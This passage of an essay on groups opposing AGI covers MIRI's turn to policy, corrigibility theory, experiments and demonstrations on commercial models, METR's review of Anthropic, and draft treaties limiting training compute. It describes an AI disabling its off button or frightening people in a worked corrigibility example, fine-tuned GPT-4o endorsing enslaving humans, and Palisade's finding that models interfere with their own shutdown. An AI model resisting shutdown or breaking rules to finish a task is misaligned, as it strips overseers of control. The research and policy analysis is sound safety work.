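MIRI had lost hope in its own research well before the announcement. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI started scaling back its alignment work around then. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more impressive than some of its researchers had expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

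Politicians were more receptive than MIRI had expected. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on AI risk, and opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan that it knew of. It wanted governments to agree to a moratorium or, failing that, to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a moratorium later.

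Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was where MIRI had most to offer in the long run, and that government science advisers and company leaders needed technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. A reader objected to MIRI's pessimism about alignment, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. That is a fair criticism of MIRI's forecast, but not of a halt, which would give people with new ideas more time.

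MIRI lost its best-known theorists as a result of the change. The Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of reasoning and goals, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a different subject, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided to part ways. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of their research time that year.

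A reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop the kind of research a pause is meant to allow. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this team's work to keep supporting it. This is a defensible use of a small budget, but it means MIRI relies on other people to do the work that would allow a halt to end. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence, but how to enhance human intelligence is another unsolved problem.

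### MIRI's programme and budget

MIRI's main research group is now the Technical Governance Team. When Stewart (2024) introduced it in MIRI's newsletter, the team had two members and planned to grow to between five and eight. It would look for weaknesses in companies' safety policies, answer government consultations, and design regulation that could still work as AI approached human ability. By the end of 2025, the team had helped draft an international agreement to accompany MIRI's book about superintelligence, joined working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI, and sent a researcher to brief the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers on verification. In 2026 it had six papers at a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). It also advertised an eight-week fellowship that paid $1,200 a week (*MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*).

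The communications staff, about seven people in late 2025, are trying to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. They now run AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, hoping that readers interested in those subjects will also read the argument about extinction.

MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and projected about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Research is less than 30% of the 2026 budget, and much of it is about governance. The whole budget would not pay for one frontier training run, since Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

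MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, a little over half its target. Of this, $1.6 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested in the first funding round, in 2021, of Anthropic, which does the frontier development that MIRI is campaigning to shut down.

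### Theory

Theoretical research can be done without any AI models. In a 2015 MIRI paper on corrigibility, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues studied how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. To illustrate the difficulty with made-up numbers, suppose an AI values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and expects people to press its off button with a probability of 30%. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the AI, while disabling it is worth 10. The AI would therefore give up anything worth less than 3 to disable the button.

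Its designers could try to fix this by rewarding it for being shut down. If the reward is 12, the AI prefers shutdown to finishing the task, and may frighten people into pressing the button. If the reward is exactly 10, the AI has no preference. It will not resist, but it has no reason to repair a broken button or to put one on any other AI it builds. Soares and colleagues studied corrections of this kind and found that each left gaps.

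This work can rule out a design before anyone spends money on it. But it describes an AI designed to maximise a fixed quantity. Today's models are trained rather than designed in this way, and nobody knows how closely they resemble such an AI. Researchers need to test models to find out.

### Experiments on other companies' models

Outsiders can do more of this testing than the "must build" argument suggests. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of a model further on their own examples. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

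The team also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but in this version the user had requested the code for a computer security class. That model behaved normally, so the insecure code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in open-weight models, which anyone can download and study. OpenAI later found internal features in its own models that controlled the behaviour, and independent researchers found something similar in a small open model. The discovery, and even much of the explanation, therefore did not require a frontier developer.

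But this research depends on companies selling access or giving their models away. OpenAI could close the service or replace the model, and then nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. Outsiders also can't test how a frontier model would have turned out if it had been trained differently from the start. Released weights are among the best research tools outsiders have, which creates a conflict for anti-AGI groups. Many people who fear AGI want to stop companies releasing the weights of powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

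### Demonstrations for lawmakers

Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, designs experiments mainly for policymakers and the public. Its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, used to work on security at Anthropic. Palisade has found that some commercial models will break rules or interfere with their own shutdown when this helps them complete a task.

Demonstrations are useful for persuading politicians, who can watch a product their constituents already use do something its maker did not intend, without having to follow the reasoning about instrumental convergence. Their staff can then ask the company for an explanation. Journalists can also report a demonstration more easily than a theory, and Palisade's experiments received a good deal of press coverage in 2025.

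The drawback is that a striking example is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations that researchers might construct. If they try 100 of them, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A politician who sees only that case could think the behaviour is common. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute made a broader complaint, comparing research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human motives into the apes' behaviour.

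Two Google DeepMind researchers also argued that the models in Palisade's shutdown test were confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade ran more tests with clearer wording and maintained that confusion was not the whole explanation. The cause matters for policy, even though a model that ignores a shutdown instruction out of confusion still keeps running. If the cause is confusion, the company can probably fix it in the next version, and a politician could reasonably conclude that ordinary product testing is enough. To justify a ban from this test, Palisade also has to argue that such fixes will fail on much more capable systems, and no experiment on a current model can settle that.

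### Forecasts

Campaigners also need to know how long they have. Many forecasters use a measure published by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In its first paper on this, in March 2025, METR put the best model's horizon at about one hour and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress in 2024 looked faster, with a doubling about every four months.

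The horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours. At the slower rate that takes 52 months from March 2025, until the middle of 2029. At the faster rate it takes 30 months, until about September 2027. A campaign for a treaty would therefore have almost two years longer at the slower rate. Both calculations assume that the trend continues, and that success on self-contained software tasks is a good guide to other work. METR has since warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

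A forecast can still reach people who would not read a technical paper. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. The US vice president, JD Vance, said soon afterwards that he had read it. A convincing forecast that AGI is close might alarm a government, but it might also persuade an investor to put more money into building it.

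### Checking a ban

An agreement to stop is unlikely to work if nobody can tell who is breaking it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. Developers would declare their training runs, and inspectors would check the records of a random sample of chips against those declarations. Inspectors could also repeat short parts of the declared training to check that it was genuine.

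The sample can be small. If a country has a million registered chips and uses 1% of them for forbidden training, a sample of *n* chips has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one of those. For 300 chips, that is 95%. But inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10²¹ operations in a month of ordinary training. A secret site with 1,000 of them would need ten months to reach 10²⁵, the limit in PauseAI's proposal. It would use only one or two megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could draw without attracting much attention. Tracking chips from the factory onwards is therefore essential. Better algorithms would make even smaller hidden sites dangerous.

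Scientists faced a similar problem with the nuclear test ban. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War concluded in Geneva that about 180 monitoring posts could detect underground explosions as small as five kilotons. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion several hundredfold by setting it off in a huge cavity.

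The US government responded by spending far more on seismology, including on a worldwide network of about 120 standard stations. Seismologists learned to compare the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, because an explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar size. A test in Mississippi in 1966 reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, much less than Latter's figure.

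This research made a ban easier to defend, but it did not produce one quickly. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it still has not entered into force. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This episode is especially encouraging for campaign groups because a private organisation with no weapons obtained access that the US government had not.

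Seismologists did not need to build bombs, but they needed other people to explode some so that they could calibrate their instruments on tests of known size. Researchers on AI verification also need chips and realistic training runs, though the runs can be far smaller than those at the frontier. Verifying AI training differs in that it requires more cooperation. A bomb test shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates, but a data centre gives off heat and draws power whether it is training a new model or running an existing one for customers, so inspectors need some help from the owner or the chip maker to tell which.

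### The warning against mirror life

Verification research assumes that a technology should not exist. In December 2024, 38 researchers argued for that conclusion about mirror life in the journal Science. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks and DNA contains right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The researchers concluded that such an organism might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to create one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe.

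Nobody had built a mirror bacterium, and the researchers thought it was at least a decade away. In a technical report of about 300 pages, they drew their conclusions from existing research in immunology and ecology. This is a good precedent for groups that refuse to build AGI, since the researchers learned enough to oppose a technology without making it. They also limited their request so that scientists could still make mirror-image molecules, which are useful in medicine and cannot reproduce.

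The scientists who warned against mirror life had a much easier task than opponents of AGI. Only a few laboratories could have attempted a mirror cell, no company was selling one, and nobody has yet tried to build one in defiance of the warning. The scientists were also unusually credible because some of them had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards one and gave the project up. Yudkowsky warned about superintelligence for two decades, but had far less effect than Hinton and Bengio did in 2023, after they had spent their careers developing the methods behind modern AI. Refusing to build a technology seems to persuade more people when the person refusing could have built it.

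### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outsiders cannot answer some questions about a company's unreleased models through theory or public access. METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best available test of how much they can learn if a developer gives them access. METR does not campaign against AGI, but it has no frontier model of its own.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on the internal version of the report, whose public version Anthropic released in August. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker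 than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it, though it could have done either.

METR's next assessment was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

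The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An outsider could have produced a rough version of this estimate from public scores, but METR's access also gave it evidence about the cause. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute, and it guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

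Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it believed, a difference Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Its internal report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outside reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. After an earlier review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report.

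However, the public can't check the most important part of the November assessment and has to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that almost no further redactions mattered to its conclusions. But that report was about whether AI agents might escape control, whereas the speed of a company's research is one of its most valuable secrets.

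Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. Anti-AGI groups can't easily dismiss this, because MIRI gave much the same reason for keeping its own research private in 2018. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Regulators could see the evidence under a duty of confidentiality. This would be less likely to help rivals than publishing it, and the public wouldn't have to rely on a single evaluator.

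Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. That figure would have been especially useful because a frontier developer that justifies itself by its safety research ought to be able to show how much it does. Gan's model had to assume a share of 5%.

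METR acknowledges that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Despite these serious pressures, METR has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. A group like MIRI would face a more basic problem, because a company is unlikely to open its records to people campaigning to shut it down. Such a group can use what METR publishes, but it has to take the redacted parts on trust, and companies don't have to give METR access again unless a law requires it.

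### Whether safety research speeds up AGI

Even with good evidence, safety research would not be justified if it brought AGI much closer. The standard example of this risk is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and they then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 to teach goals that are hard to write down. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

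OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, trained with the same method, came out later that year and set off a wave of investment. If that investment brought AGI forward by years, there is a strong case that this safety research did more harm than good.

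Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, so the method changed the timing only a little. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what the models could do and made later progress more abrupt. The first point is plausible, since training a model on examples of good answers achieves much of the same effect. But "soon" doesn't specify how long the delay would have been, and the founders' argument for starting AI companies, that "others will build it anyway", left the same question open. The length matters because people who want a treaty would value even one more year.

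A smaller example comes from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Within a year, other researchers used a test based on induction heads to design a faster alternative to the standard architecture. This probably did little to speed up AGI, but it was the kind of step from understanding models to improving them that Soares had worried about.

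Whether such side effects are acceptable depends on how much safety research remains. Suppose a discovery saves safety researchers six months but brings AGI forward by two. If alignment needs five more years of work, the net gain of four months is useful. If it needs thirty, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023, the discovery barely changes researchers' chances of finishing in time, and campaigners have two fewer months to get a ban. This is one reason people who agree that AGI is dangerous disagree about whether to publish.

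In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities tried to measure part of the overlap. They reduced dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability tests to one number per model, then calculated how closely that number correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models nearly always score as safer, and one near −1 means that they nearly always score as more dangerous.

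| Benchmark | What it tests | Approximate correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.8 |
| Calibration error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.2 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.9 |

About half the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability. A researcher can appear to make safety progress on these just by using a bigger model. The others are more useful to safety researchers because developers will not make progress on them merely by scaling up. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The same idea is behind the 2026 proposal for a fund that would refuse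 to pay for work too closely correlated with capability.

However, these correlations do not measure how much a piece of research speeds up AGI. Training on human feedback slightly lowered the scores of OpenAI's models on some standard tests, so a fund that looked only at benchmarks might have approved it as harmless. But its largest effect was to make a product that people wanted to use, which benchmark scores would not have shown.

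Groups that refuse to build have an advantage because they can choose subjects with little commercial value. Research on how to track chips, for example, does not improve chatbots. Their experiments on commercial models are less clearly harmless, because when Palisade finds a flaw, the developer learns about it for free and can sell a more reliable product. That seems acceptable if the finding also helps to bring about a law, but not if the only result is a better product.

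### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Connor Leahy tried several positions between building and refusing to build. As a student in Munich in 2019, he attempted to reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI had partly withheld as too dangerous, and planned to publish the result. He decided not to publish after talking to people at OpenAI and MIRI. A year later he helped found EleutherAI, which released large language models openly. Its members argued that companies would build such models anyway, and that outside researchers needed some to study.

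EleutherAI was right that outside researchers needed models to study. In 2023, after Leahy had left, it released Pythia, a set of sixteen models with copies saved throughout training, which let outsiders study how abilities develop. But EleutherAI could not limit the use of its work to safety researchers. It had also published the Pile, a large collection of text for training models, and Meta used part of it to train LLaMA.

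Leahy founded Conjecture in London in 2022 with Sid Black, also of EleutherAI, and Gabriel Alfour. The company aimed to make AI safe, was funded by venture capital, and had a policy of keeping dangerous ideas secret. Its main proposal, from 2023, was cognitive emulation. Developers would build a system from smaller steps that imitated human reasoning and that people could check, rather than train one enormous model whose reasoning nobody could follow. The system was supposed to have roughly human abilities and limits. At the same time, Leahy was calling for a halt to the race to AGI, and he attended the Bletchley Park summit.

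The two positions are compatible, because someone can oppose one way of building a technology and offer another. A working alternative would also have answered the complaint that campaigners only want to stop things. But a system that can do everything a person can would count as AGI under most definitions. A customer could run thousands of copies at once, or replace the slow, checkable steps with something faster and less transparent.

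Conjecture also depended on investors, who needed it to sell products. Those products had to compete with the general models it warned about, which kept getting better and cheaper. Conjecture had almost no chance of leading the race, so it could lower the risk only if larger companies copied its approach, but they kept training large general models instead. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now the US Director of ControlAI. ControlAI is a campaign with early links to Conjecture that builds no AI and lobbies for a ban on superintelligence.

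## 2024 to 2026: from a pause to a ban, and the draft treaties

ControlAI had a plan for a ban before Leahy joined the organisation. In October 2024 its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, which aimed to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, whereas the pause letter had asked for six months. A year later the Future of Life Institute was also calling for a prohibition, and MIRI was drafting an international agreement to put one into effect.

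### Twenty years, or no end date

Miotti and his co-authors propose that countries ban superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can escape from the computers it runs on. The last two bans matter because a law against superintelligence alone might not apply until somebody had built it. Countries would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry from destroying the ban, while scientists learned enough about intelligence to build powerful AI that people could control. The ban's 20-year term gives governments a definite period to plan for, but nobody knows how long alignment will take.

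Yudkowsky and Soares gave no end date in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI models rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model scores well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but produced people who like sweet food and invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect an AI's goals to end up just as far from what its developers wanted, and a superintelligence to use the world's resources for those goals, killing everyone as a side effect.

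They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research on more efficient AI methods.

Reviews were mixed. The Guardian recommended the book, while Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, found it exasperating to read. Two critics who take AI risk seriously raised more substantial objections. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book's comparison of AI training with evolution was weak, because developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution had no aim and never checked its results. He also thought the book treated any misalignment as catastrophic. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, argued that the book's case depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from failures that do not kill them.

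These are good objections to the certainty in the title. They are weaker objections to a ban, because someone who thinks the book is 90% likely to be wrong still faces a 10% chance of extinction. MIRI's treaty drafters use this argument and point out that governments require strict precautions against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

### The 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 statement about extinction.

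This prohibition would put the burden of proof on developers, because it would last until somebody showed that it should end, whereas a pause ends unless somebody extends it. But the institute did not say how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would count them, or whether public support means a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. Without those definitions, a government that wanted to resume development could probably find a panel of experts to agree with it.

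The new demand was also smaller in one respect. The 2023 letter would have immediately stopped companies from training their next models, while the 2025 statement would let them train anything short of superintelligence. Nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins, so a workable ban has to stop development at some earlier point that inspectors can measure.

### Limits on training

MIRI's Technical Governance Team chose such a point in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and describes its numbers as best guesses. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is similar to one half of the definition in the Sanders–Casar bill. Nobody can safely test for that ability,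 so the agreement would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

The limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

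The computing needed to train a model is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just under the limit.

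The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models, but companies could not train successors of the same size. PauseAI's limit is ten times higher, at 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues set theirs low partly because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same computation. They would also allow supervised training above 10²⁴ for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

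### Registering the chips

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would notice the rule. An H100 can do at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the standard 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for training, 16 of them do 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a second. The same calculation for larger clusters gives:

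| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues get faster times for 16 chips, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Under either set of assumptions, someone with a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored range but would need years to reach the prohibited one. The owner of a very large data centre can't hide it but could break the limit in an afternoon, so occasional inspections would be useless there.

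Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The authors think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To stop someone from splitting a large run across many small sites, they count chips as one cluster if a fast network connects them, and also limit a cluster's total memory.

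New chips would be easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Members of the agreement could keep buying chips, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. This would give countries a reason to join even if they are not afraid of superintelligence.

Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips are doing. With present methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables between its chips could serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also use cameras and power readings, or repeat some of the declared work. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous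 work. If inspectors could not tell which kind the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Research, inspection and force

The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would cover methods of training across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

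The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Inspectors from both countries would be present at every training run above 10²² FLOP, and both would have to approve it in writing. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. If a country suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

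If a country broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not annex territory.

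A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment. This requirement goes well beyond the withdrawal clauses in existing arms treaties. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and endured the sanctions.

The agreement has no end date. The paper suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. These conditions are more demanding than the Future of Life Institute's and somewhat more specific. The paper also describes how countries could accept the agreement in steps, beginning with joint declarations by the American and Chinese leaders.

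### Why MIRI prefers a halt

Six months before the draft, two of its authors, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, had compared a halt with other paths in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control everyone else's. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies compete under little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold AI back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They rated the risks of each path as follows:

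| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer a halt mainly because they think it is the only path with a low risk of losing control of AI. A national project might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would still have to align a superintelligence in a hurry. Threat of Sabotage would slow everyone down without much cooperation, but only if security kept out criminals while still letting rival governments see what was happening, and that balance would be difficult to maintain.

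The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they assume that the halt succeeds. This makes the comparison a little unfair, because a country that signed the treaty and then cheated could bring back the risks of the other paths. The low rating for war is especially doubtful for an agreement that permits air strikes. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is hard to achieve and is not a complete strategy, since people would still have to solve alignment before it ended.

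### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would weaken MIRI's limits, just as they would PauseAI's. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection.

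Most published estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, which range from a little under three times a year to about four. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI's own governance team, gives a much higher estimate. It compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the computing required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At 16, the computing needed for a given ability would fall from the prohibited level to the unmonitored one in 20 months, and at 60 it would take less than 14.

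A reader in the LessWrong discussion of that post thought this was an overestimate. It measures how cheaply developers can catch up with existing models, which they can do partly by training on the answers of stronger ones. An agreement that stopped anyone from training stronger models would gradually make such progress harder. But people could still copy existing models, so even a ban that completely stopped new research might begin with a year or two of catching up.

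OpenAI's records from 2026 are the newest evidence, but they are hard to interpret. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it to be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Either better algorithms or bigger training runs could explain this. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had been building up. In that case, a limit on computing would have prevented some of the jump.

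*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this view, since it ruled out faster growth in training compute there. A compute limit is therefore unlikely to last for decades without restrictions on research.

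Scher and colleagues agree, and give this as their main reason for including those restrictions. The head of the agreement's technical body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days if there was a security risk, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. This helps against steady progress but would do little against a sudden discovery such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

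Another answer is to limit pretraining loss instead of computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a FLOP limit, this would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms. But it would miss the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had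 about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. MIRI's limit does count reinforcement learning, so the two measures have different gaps and a treaty would be safer with both.

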